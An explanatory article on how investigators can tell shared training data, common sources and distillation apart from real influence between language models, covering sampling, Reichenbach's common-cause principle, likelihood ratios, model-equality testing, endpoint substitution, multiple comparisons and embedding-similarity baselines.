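# Telling shared training data from real influence when different language models produce similar outputs

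## How two language models come to write the same thing

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others build such models separately, yet the models often give similar answers, sometimes in the same words. The models may have learned from the same websites, or one developer may have trained its model on text that a rival's model wrote. Some people say that the models have "synchronised". Two matching answers alone are usually consistent with all of these explanations.

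Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected a large set of such matches. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and gathered 50 answers per request from each model. Asked for a short description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". In another case, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus gave the same complete answer word for word, a motto beginning "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success". Both models are Alibaba's, so that match is poor evidence about models from separate developers.

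Jiang and colleagues write that the exact causes of the similarity "remain unclear" because developers keep their training details private. They suggest shared data pipelines or contamination with machine-written text as possible causes, and leave the causal analysis to later work. Their similarity scores, which average between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models, cannot establish the cause either, because interpreting them requires a baseline.

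### Training and sampling

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it gives high probability to the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A token is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model continues any text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions.

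Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes three common stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example instructions and answers. The developer then trains it to favor the kinds of replies that people or other models preferred when ranking several answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct outputs. Any of these stages can introduce material that a competitor also used.

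When the finished model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, a model has written "Time is a" and gives 60% to "river" and 40% to "thief". It writes "river" 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% at temperature 0.5, and practically always near zero.

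Two unrelated models with those same odds both write "river" in 36% of paired draws at temperature 1, and every time near temperature zero. Lowering the temperature turns a mild shared preference into perfect agreement, without either model influencing the other. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so a low temperature does not explain the overlaps they found. However, they also used a top-p setting of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability and discards the rarest continuations.

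### The routes to a match

The simplest explanation is that the task allows few answers. If two models both name Lisbon as the capital of Portugal, we can't infer anything about their history from the match. Open-ended requests can also allow fewer answers than they seem to. The iPhone request contained the words "iPhone" and "bold", which both appear in the shared phrases, and product copy of two or three sentences leaves little room for other variation.

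Two models may also write the same thing because they learned from the same web text. Developers collect pretraining text from overlapping sources. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of the internals of small models, lists Dolma as the pretraining collection for OLMo-2-1B and SlimPajama as the one for TinyLlama-1.1B. Different teams assembled these collections, but both draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If the phrase "elevate your iPhone" appears on ten thousand shop pages, both models will have learned it from many of the same pages.

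Two models can produce the same output even if they share no training pages, because human writing repeats the same conventions. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI about 300 times for 200 dates in world history. Two lists from ChatGPT shared on average 18 events in 100, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini shared 14. He was more struck by the omissions. Among some 70,000 entries, the fall of Rome in 476 appeared hundreds of times and the fall of Angkor in 1431 never did. Models can share this omission without copying one another, because popular history in English mostly leaves Angkor out. He also reports, second-hand from Emily Wenger's laboratory at Duke University, that models grow more similar as their training sets overlap, so convention and shared pages probably both contribute here.

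Fortier and colleagues looked for such habits earlier in training by testing base models, which have had no post-training. They gave Llama 3.1 (from Meta), OLMo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Qwen3 (from Alibaba) the opening of a helpful reply and had each complete a metaphor 100 times. For doubt, all three most often wrote "shadow", 51%, 30% and 37% of the time. For language, all three most often wrote "bridge". For time, Llama most often wrote "river" and the other two "thief", while for nostalgia each had a different metaphor (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost). So a good part of the sameness is in place before post-training begins. Its source is less clear, because Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text, which for models this recent may already include the writing of older chatbots. The experiment also covered only five topics.

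Developers may also share post-training data, or the people who write and rank it. If two companies hire the same contractor, and its style guide tells writers to open with a compliment and close with an offer of further help, both assistants will learn to do so. Fortier and colleagues tested how much effect a shared example can have by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on roughly a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for each topic they meant to test. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of later answers, compared with 1% to 12% when it used the sixth most common image. A single example had no effect with absurd food images, such as time as a sandwich, and the model picked up the sandwich image only after five to seven repetitions. At least in this small setup, shared post-training data strengthens a habit that both models already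 have much more easily than it creates a new one. Commercial training sets are far larger, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to apply to them.

AI-written text on the public web can end up in another model's training data, just as human-written text can. For example, a shopkeeper asks one company's model to describe some phone cases and posts the result, and a year later another company's crawler collects the page. The second company may not have intended to train on another model's output, or even know that it did. From the outside, this is very hard to distinguish from ordinary shared web text, because the page looks the same whoever wrote it.

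In distillation, a developer deliberately trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google reports training the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2 on a larger teacher's predictions, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes practitioners as already training on the outputs of strong competing models. The same paper notes that a teacher that can reproduce parts of its own training data will include some of it in the outputs the student trains on. The student and teacher may then share sentences written by someone else, possibly a contractor neither developer would think to mention.

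A student model can pick up its teacher's style but not all of the content. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026), 89% of the teacher's responses were English essays with headings and other formatting, and the student, Qwen3-1.7B, afterwards answered coding questions with essays about code. On 100 cooking prompts, its coverage of the expected points fell from 0.452 to 0.379, although the training text contained the right answers. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) relies on such stylistic similarities, and its scoring guide lists shared vocabulary and shared templates as signals of distillation. That is reasonable for two models already known to be teacher and student, but in a disputed case it assumes that distillation occurred, when a common style guide would produce the same similarities.

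A model can pick up another's phrasing even more directly by starting from its weights. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base, so they started with everything Llama had learned, including its turns of phrase. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by cutting parts out of Llama 3.1 and then distilling.

Besides training and the request itself, a model can pick up words from its context, the text it has in front of it when it answers. Two assistants with web search may retrieve the same manufacturer's page and both repeat its best sentence. Two businesses may have pasted the same instructions into different models. Or two models may share a channel, where one posts a draft and the other continues in the same style. In each case, neither model's weights change, and the resemblance may disappear as soon as the context is removed.

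Finally, a user can carry text from one model to another. For example, someone might ask one system for a slogan, paste it into another with a request to tidy it up, and publish a screenshot of the second reply. The second model then appears to have come up with the slogan itself, because the screenshot leaves out the message in which the user supplied it.

### Which routes count as influence

Model A influences model B if B's outputs would have been different had A's outputs been different. This definition follows the idea behind counterfactual theories of causation, which Menzies and Beebee (2024) state in *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". They add that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple version of the theory, and one difficulty arises immediately here.

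If A and B learned the same phrase from the same web pages, we can test whether A also influenced B by asking whether B would still write the phrase if A alone were different. Someone might edit A's outputs or retrain A differently, while leaving the web, the annotators and the prompt as they were. If B would still write the phrase, A did not influence B on this point. The web pages have to stay in place because removing them would take the phrase away from B too, and every resemblance would then look like influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes a family of theories that understand causes in this way, as means of manipulating effects. Where someone can actually change A alone, the test can be run as an experiment.

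A channel is the specific route by which influence travels from model A to model B, and transmission is the passage of influence along it. Influence is direct when B, or B's training, uses material taken straight from A, and indirect when someone else publishes, edits or passes on that material first. A common source is text, annotators or conventions that shaped both models, making them similar without either influencing the other.

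| Route | Did A influence B? | Direct? |
|---|---|---|
| The task allows few answers | No | |
| Shared web text by people | No, common source | |
| Human convention | No, common source | |
| Shared post-training data or annotators | No, common source, unless the annotators took their answers from A | Indirect in that case |
| AI-written text on the public web | Yes if A wrote it; common source if a third model did | Indirect |
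| Distillation | Yes if A was the teacher; common source if a third model taught both | Direct |
| Copied weights | Yes if B began as a copy of A; common source if both began as copies of a third model | Direct |
| Shared instructions or retrieved pages | No, unless A wrote them | Indirect in that case |
| Messages from A to B at run time | Yes | Direct |
| A user pastes A's text into B | Yes, in that conversation | Indirect |

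Copied weights fit the definition a little awkwardly, because B receives A's weights without being trained on A's outputs. The test still works, because if the developer had trained A to write differently before the copying, B would also have started out writing differently.

Two models can produce similar outputs because both derive from a third, either by training on its outputs or by starting from it as a base model. An investigator who compares only the two may wrongly conclude that one copied the other. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, for example, were both trained from the same base model.

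Influence between models is not in itself evidence that anyone did wrong. Companies routinely distill their own models, and one model can influence another indirectly through the web without anyone knowing. Influence can also occur without any similarity that a reader would notice, so similarity is not the only trace to look for.

### The common-cause problem

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its standard form in a 1956 book. If two events occur together more often than chance would predict, then either one causes the other or some third thing causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. They eat together, and the food is bad one night in ten. When the food is bad, each falls ill with probability 0.8,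 and otherwise with probability 0.1.

Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17). Both are actually ill on 7.3% of nights (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01), about two and a half times as often, even though neither has infected the other. Someone who knew only the attendance record could easily conclude otherwise.

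The solution is to look at the bad nights separately. Both are ill on 64% of those nights, which is the rate independent draws would give (0.8 × 0.8). In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause "screens off" one event from the other, meaning that the extra agreement disappears once the cause is held fixed. For language models, this means comparing them on prompts where the shared sources are known and checking whether they still agree more than those sources can explain. But according to the encyclopedia, if there are two common causes and the investigator holds only one fixed, the other still produces a correlation. Even after the investigator accounts for shared web pages, a shared annotator can produce extra agreement that looks like influence.

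A single striking match is weaker than a correlation, which requires something that varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* points out that the similar bones of humans, bats and whales are not a correlation in the probabilistic sense, though they may be good evidence of common ancestry. If models A and B always write that time is a river, their answers match, but nobody has yet seen B's answer change when A's does.

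Anthropologists faced the same problem long before. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent in about 350 societies, and read the pattern as a general law of social development. The statistician Francis Galton objected in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, published the following year. Some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original" (quoted in Bromham and Yaxley, 2023, *Neighbours and relatives*). Tribes might also have borrowed customs from their neighbours. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem, and it has almost exactly the same structure as the problem with language models. Borrowing corresponds to influence, common descent to a common source, and separate development to two models that reach the same answer because the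 task leads there.

Researchers still sometimes mistake related cases for independent ones. Bromham and Yaxley give the example of a significant correlation between a country's Nobel prizes and its IKEA stores, which exists because northern Europe has many of both. In a more serious case, *From Text to Thought* reports that an often-cited link between how common disease is in a society and how politically conservative it is stopped being significant once the analysis allowed for shared language families and regions. Counting related countries such as Italy and Spain as independent observations had made the evidence look stronger than it was. Treating two models that learned from the same web pages as independent sources overstates the evidence in the same way.

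### How much a match should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if there was influence, divided by its probability if there was none and common sources did all the work. Multiply it by the odds before the observation and the result is the odds after:

odds after = odds before × P(observation, given influence) / P(observation, given no influence)

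In a made-up example, an investigator puts the odds of influence at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A test then gives a result that occurs in 61% of cases with influence and 50% of cases without. The ratio is 0.61/0.50 = 1.22, so the odds become 1.22 to 9 and the probability rises to about 12%. The result is evidence of influence, but it is too weak to justify accusing a company.

Twenty-three such results, all pointing the same way, would take the investigator past 90%, but only if the results are independent. Galton's objection applies here too. Twenty-three prompts about phone cases that all draw on the same shop pages may provide little more evidence than one.

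Suppose instead that the investigator had planted a canary, a unique random string that nobody would write by accident, in A's outputs, and that B later reproduces it. Say that this happens in 30% of cases where B's training included those outputs, and in one case in a million where it did not. The ratio is 300,000, which raises odds of 1 to 9 to about 33,000 to 1. B was therefore almost certainly exposed to the string, but the odds don't show how. If someone had quoted the string on a public forum, B may have learned it there, and the influence would be indirect.

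The two tests differ so much because of the fraction's denominator, which is also where arguments about matching text usually go wrong. The denominator should be the probability that two models trained on the same web text and given the same request would both produce a phrase like "Elevate your iPhone with our" without any contact between them. For advertising copy, that probability could be quite high. People instead ask how likely two independent writers would be to produce the same phrase. That probability is tiny, but it is irrelevant because the models were never independent.

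A canary's absence, however, is only weak evidence against exposure. With the same figures, the canary would be absent 70% of the time with exposure and almost 100% of the time without it, so the investigator's estimate of the probability of exposure falls only from 10% to about 7%.

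## Stating the claim and collecting the outputs

The claim that two models have "synchronised" is unclear about which model changed and what changed it. It also fits almost any outcome, because if the models disagree next month, they may have drifted apart again. Before collecting any outputs, an investigator should rewrite the claim so that some possible result would count against it.

Model Theory's anonymous blog post *Three AI Models Wrote the Same Code Without Talking to Each Other* describes a real match that is useful for practice. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each received the same open-ended creative coding task, and at least 6 of the 1,157 resulting pages included the instruction "Move to disturb". The prompt did not contain the phrase, and no model could read another's files. The post attributes the match to shared training data but doesn't identify any training page the models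 had in common. Someone else could cite the same match as proof that the models had synchronised. The table restates this second explanation as a testable claim about two models, A and B, using invented dates and thresholds.

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Source | Model A, January 2026 version |
| Recipient | Model B, June 2026 version |
| Channel | Web pages containing A's code, which B's developer collected as training text |
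| Time window | Pages published from February to April 2026 |
| Output feature | The words "move to disturb", in any capitalisation, in a page that B writes |
| Result that would refute it | B's June version uses the phrase less than 2 percentage points more often than B's January version, or a comparison model trained without those pages shows as large a rise |

Which comparisons are fair depends on the channel of influence. Here the channel is training, so B's January version can serve as the "before" measurement. If the claim were about live messages, an old version would help little, but the investigator might be able to assign contact between the models at random. A claim that A and B influenced each other needs separate evidence for each direction.

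The refuting result also determines how much text to collect. "Move to disturb" appeared in about 0.5% of the pages, so a hundred pages from B's January version would usually contain it once or not at all. A sample that small could easily miss a rise to 2.5%. With 1,000 pages from each version, the expected counts are 5 and 25, and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. Even then, the rise could be a common-source effect if people started using the phrase on their own pages in the same months.

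### Checking that there are two systems

Two products can give matching answers because the same model is behind both. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to models hosted by many companies, and Bruckner (2026) notes in *One Token Is Enough* that several of its catalogue names often lead to the same checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights. He asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages, and measured how far apart their answer distributions were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The typical distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between two different models. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an openly available Qwen model. If these two write the same slogan, the same model may well have produced both.

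Sometimes one model is built from another's weights. Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. In such cases, copied weights are the obvious explanation for any shared phrasing.

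A single service may also route requests between models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option to have the API (the interface through which software sends requests) pass a declined request to another Claude model within the same call. The response names the model that answered, but a script that saves only the text will lose that information. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Opus 5 is the replacement for blocked biology requests. A careless comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 5 on biology questions could therefore partly compare Opus 5 with itself.

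Resold access is even riskier. Researchers who can't buy a model directly sometimes use unofficial resellers, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints (addresses through which a service offers a model) from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a test of whether their answers matched the advertised model's known patterns. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a poor score doesn't identify the model behind the endpoint. If a reseller answers requests for two expensive models with the same cheap one, the two will appear to produce very similar outputs.

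Even an honest intermediary may add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compared the input token counts reported by 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the counts that the official message format should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because of hidden instructions. *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, left out 25 others because every available provider added hidden prompts. An intermediary that gives two models the same instructions can make their outputs similar without either developer's involvement.

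The safest way to be sure which model produced an output is to use the developer's own API, or to run the weights locally if the developer has released them. Asking the model what it is isn't reliable, since some models give another model's name.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

When direct access isn't possible, an investigator can compare the outputs statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a method for checking whether a company that hosts a model is serving the weights it claims. The same method works on any two services. Its null hypothesis is that both services have the same probability of giving any particular answer to any particular prompt.

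The investigator sends the same prompts to both services and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. For every two answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the services return only plain text. It then combines three averages:

difference = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

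Suppose two answers from A match at 12 positions on average, two from B at 11, and one from each at 9. The difference is 12 + 11 − 2 × 9 = 5. If A and B were the same model, an answer from A would match B's answers as much as it matches A's other answers, and the difference would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues use a scaled version of this count.

To find out whether 5 is large, the software shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the answers, keeping each answer with its prompt, and recalculates the difference. It does this a thousand times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If the p-value is very small, the investigator rejects the hypothesis that the two services answer alike.

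Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, its probability of detecting a difference that exists. With ten answers per prompt, the median power to detect subtle changes, such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark, was 77.4%. The test distinguished nearly all pairs of different models every time, but for closely related Llama models its power fell to about 75%. It would therefore find no difference between two such models about a quarter of the time.

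A rejection is hard to interpret too. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. It could still have been Llama with compressed weights or altered settings.

Hidden prompts can also make a test report a difference between models with identical weights. Wang and colleagues changed only the system message of five models, in three ways each. Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, and RUT, a newer test based on how a reference model ranks each answer, did so in 8. Model Equality Testing made this error for three of the five models even when the system message was a single space.

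The paper's own method, AgentProv, compares models by their choice of tools rather than their wording. It offers a model several equivalent tools, such as different companies' calendar apps, and records which one the model picks. AgentProv gave one false alarm in the same 15 cases and distinguished the two models in each of the 630 pairs among 36 models. It missed some partial substitutions, such as when a simulated service sent half its requests to GPT-4o and the other half to the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

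*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, focuses on providers that divert some requests to another model. Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, so the company set its alarm thresholds high enough to allow for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. At thresholds set this way, Model Equality Testing and RUT never detected a provider that diverted 10% of 200 requests. The company's own method detected its main test cases between 33% and 100% of the time, but it requires the advertised model's weights.

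In a dispute about two services, it therefore makes sense to compare the distance between them with the distances between known pairs, including both the same model served by two providers and two different models. The distances for these two kinds of pairs can overlap. In Bruckner's data, ten of the 34 cases in which two providers served the same model were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. He overstates this when he says those ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, because typical different models are much farther apart. A distance as small as the one between Palmyra and Qwen is strong evidence of a single model, but a middling distance is weak evidence either way.

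### Collecting the outputs

Before collecting any answers, the investigator should write down the prompts, settings, number of samples, output feature, threshold and reasons for excluding data, preferably in a public, dated document. This makes later departures from the plan visible. A small pilot can expose practical problems. Bruckner piloted his study on 14 models, registered his plan, and kept the pilot data out of the main analysis. He later raised his limit on answer length from 12 tokens to 16 because some services rejected the lower limit, and he reported the change.

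Every answer should come from a fresh session. If a model can see its earlier answers, it may repeat or avoid them, so the new answer is no longer a separate sample. Memory, web search, connected apps and uploaded files should be off, because they bring in text that the other model doesn't have. Anthropic notes that its safety checks read memory and search results as well as the user's message, so these features can also change which model answers.

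The prompts should be identical character for character, with the same system prompt, temperature, top-p and length limit. However, some services ignore the settings they receive. Bruckner switched off the models' written reasoning, yet 0.76% of responses still included some, and he excluded those. He also shuffled the order of the requests, which spreads the gaps across all the prompts if a service begins refusing requests halfway through the day.

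For each request, the log should contain the full prompt and response, the date and time, the settings, the provider, the model version requested and the version named in the response. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that a service keeps the same dated label while its configuration changes. Recording the date and collecting from both services in the same period both let a later reader separate differences between the two models from changes made between collections.

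The number of samples needed depends on the claim. Gao and colleagues used about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, and Bruckner used up to 30 per question in each language. More answers to one prompt give a better estimate of how a model responds to that prompt, but a claim about the model's general habits needs more prompts, covering different topics.

Finally, the investigator should keep every output, including refusals, blanks and errors, and should not score a missing answer as a disagreement. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to recognise models of the same family from the input token counts their services reported. In the final test, rate limits and missing counts left only 6 of 12 pairs usable. Four of the six unusable pairs came from different families, so scoring missing data as "different" would have given Chen four correct answers without usable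 data.

### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Sampling at temperature zero is not random, so fifty runs of the same prompt should all produce the same answer. Small differences in computation can still change the answer, but Bruckner found that 90.4% of his questions got the same answer on every run from a given provider.

If models A and B both answer "Time is a river" in fifty such runs, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 matching pairs. Together they count as only one observation, that the two models have the same most common answer to one prompt. A second prompt would add more information than the other 49 runs did. Two or three repeats are still useful for checking that the service is stable.

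Gao and colleagues make the related objection that temperature-zero comparisons show only each model's top choice, not how much more probable it is than the alternatives.

At temperature 1, repeated answers are informative even when they are all identical. Qwen3-Max gave 42 as its "random" number in all 30 of Bruckner's English samples, which shows that it is very likely to answer 42. Repeats add no information, however, if the service saves its first answer and replays it. Replayed answers should arrive unusually fast, so Bruckner looked for identical answers that came back almost instantly. He found no sign of replaying.

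### How many matches to expect by chance

The more answers an investigator compares, the more remarkable the best match will look. With the design that Jiang and colleagues used, the numbers are:

- 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs of models
- 300 × 100 prompts × 50 × 50 answers = 75,000,000 pairs of answers from different models

If a kind of overlap has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given pair of answers, it should appear about 75 times in this collection even without any influence. Someone could publish the best three matches and truthfully call each one a one-in-a-million match, but the three would not be evidence of influence.

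The 75 million pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in many of them. The expected number of matches is still 75, but they will be clustered. If two models each write the same slogan in 10 of their 50 answers, that slogan alone produces 100 matching pairs. The average similarities that Jiang and colleagues report avoid the selection problem because they use every answer, but the iPhone phrases are subject to it because they were chosen as striking examples.

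The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Suppose an investigator runs one test on each of the 300 model pairs and accepts any p-value below 0.05. If no model influenced another, about 15 pairs will still pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each pair's p-value must be at most 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. The chance of at least one false alarm among all 300 is then at most 5%. Gao and colleagues used this correction when they tested endpoints on three sets of prompts, with a threshold of 0.01/3 for each.

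A shuffling test needs at least 5,999 shuffles to reach the stricter threshold of 0.05/300. With only a thousand, the p-value can't fall below about 0.001, so no pair could pass, however different its answers were.

Holm's method, which *API-TAIL* uses for some of its comparisons, is slightly less strict. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/300, the next with 0.05/299, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the tests overlap, as they do here because each model belongs to 24 pairs.

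Neither correction works if nobody knows how many comparisons there were. Model Theory found "Move to disturb" by reading through and searching more than a thousand pages. Thousands of other phrases could have matched and looked just as striking, and the post gives no count of them. It also presents a chi-squared test with p < 0.001 as evidence of convergence, but the test was for whether the choice of technology depended on the model, so the result means the models chose differently.

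A held-out prompt set solves the problem more cleanly. The investigator divides the prompts into two groups before reading any answers and searches the first group freely. They then write down one phrase and one threshold, and test them once on the second group. Only that result counts as a test of the claim. Rewordings of one request belong in the same group, because Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps between answers to paraphrased prompts.

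Chen's study shows how much difference this can make. On 12 pairs of models used for development, a threshold score of 0.725 separated every same-family pair from the rest. Chen then applied the same threshold to the held-out pairs, where it recognised only two of the four usable same-family pairs. Four is a small number, but without the held-out pairs Chen would have had a perfect result to publish. Chen notes that anyone who revises the method after seeing this failure needs a new held-out set to test it on.

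A screenshot of two matching answers doesn't show how many prompts people tried, how often they pressed "regenerate", or how many others tried the same thing and found nothing worth posting. If a match has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt and 10,000 people try once, about ten of them will get one. Someone would almost certainly have a screenshot to post whether or not there was any influence, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It can still suggest a prompt and a phrase to test on fresh samples, with the screenshot itself left out of the count.

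## Baselines for similar wording

Most claims that two models sound alike are about answers that are similar but not identical. To test such a claim, an investigator needs a similarity score and a baseline, meaning the score two models would get if neither had influenced the other. The usual scores either count shared wording or use a separate model to compare the texts, and one kind can be high when the other is low for the same pair of answers.

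### Word overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. Software can compare two texts by dividing the number of distinct n-grams that appear in both by the number that appear in either. This ratio, called Jaccard similarity, ranges from 0 to 1. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" share the two-word runs "time is" and "is a", while "a river" and "a thief" each appear in only one of them. Two of the four distinct runs are shared, so the score is 0.5. "The hours flow downstream" shares no two-word runs with "time is a river" and scores 0, although it expresses the same idea.

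Word overlap detects copied phrasing but misses paraphrase. It works for testing claims about specific wording, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Longer sequences of shared words are more useful than short ones such as "is a", which appear in almost any two English texts.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared answers from 23 openly available models with answers from human volunteers in 13 languages. They measured overlap in runs of four characters rather than in words, because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average overlap score of 0.275, compared with 0.133 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which gave them more chances to overlap, but the gap hardly changed when Davey and colleagues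 cut every answer to its first 500 characters.

They also averaged over pairs of answers instead of pooling them. Each prompt had 50 answers from each model but only about three from people. A larger pool repeats more of its own n-grams, so pooling would have made the models look repetitive even if they wrote like people.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors u and v:

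cosine = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

If each text were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

The cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings can be high when they express a similar idea in different words, such as "time is a river" and "the hours flow downstream". But it also rises when the texts share a topic, language, format or tone, and the single number doesn't show which of these raised it. Papers sometimes print cosines as percentages, but a similarity of 71% doesn't mean that 71% of the words match or that 71% of the answers express the same idea.

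The scale also depends on the embedding model. Davey and colleagues ran the same human answers through three models. The average similarity between two people's answers was 0.657 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 0.666 with Qwen3-Embedding and 0.727 with BGE-M3. With a cut-off of 0.7, the average pair would count as similar only under BGE-M3. A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from ordinary, unrelated writers answering the same prompts, measured with the same embedding model.

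### The "Artificial Hivemind" scores

Jiang and colleagues took their 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended questions they filtered from people's messages to GPT-4. People then checked that the 100 were open-ended. Jiang and colleagues embedded the answers with text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarities for each pair of models. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, printed in the paper as 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Qwen-Max and 0.81 with GPT-4o. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

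For comparison, they paired answers at random from the whole collection, and those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline exaggerates how unusual 0.8 is, because with 100 requests in the collection, about 99% of random pairs answer different requests. One answer might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, and two such texts will differ whoever writes them.

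### A stricter baseline for the same answers

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared privately. The reanalysis covered 50 of the original prompts and used the same embedding model. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, which confirms the original reference range.

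Schaeffer and colleagues then measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A clustering algorithm grouped the answers to all 50 prompts by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups had a median cosine of 0.723. For 15 of the prompts, Claude Fable 5 also labelled the main idea in 100 answers per prompt, and pairs with different labels had a median cosine of 0.703. The labels are a useful second check because they come from the text alone, while the clustering relies on the same embeddings it is meant to check.

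| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (figures from Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

Answering the same prompt thus raises the median from about 0.11 to about 0.7, even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the 0.8 threshold can't separate shared ideas from a shared prompt and style. Some effect remains, because the original same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs (61.2/32 = 1.9 and 61.2/20 = 3.1).

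That ratio is weaker evidence about separate developers than it seems. The 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, which Jiang and colleagues generated with min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety. Their chart also appears to count average similarities per request, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted individual pairs. The averages between different models are more relevant. The least similar models average 0.71, barely above the level for different ideas, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are about 0.1 above it. This comparison is also rough, because it sets averages against medians and the two sets of models differ.

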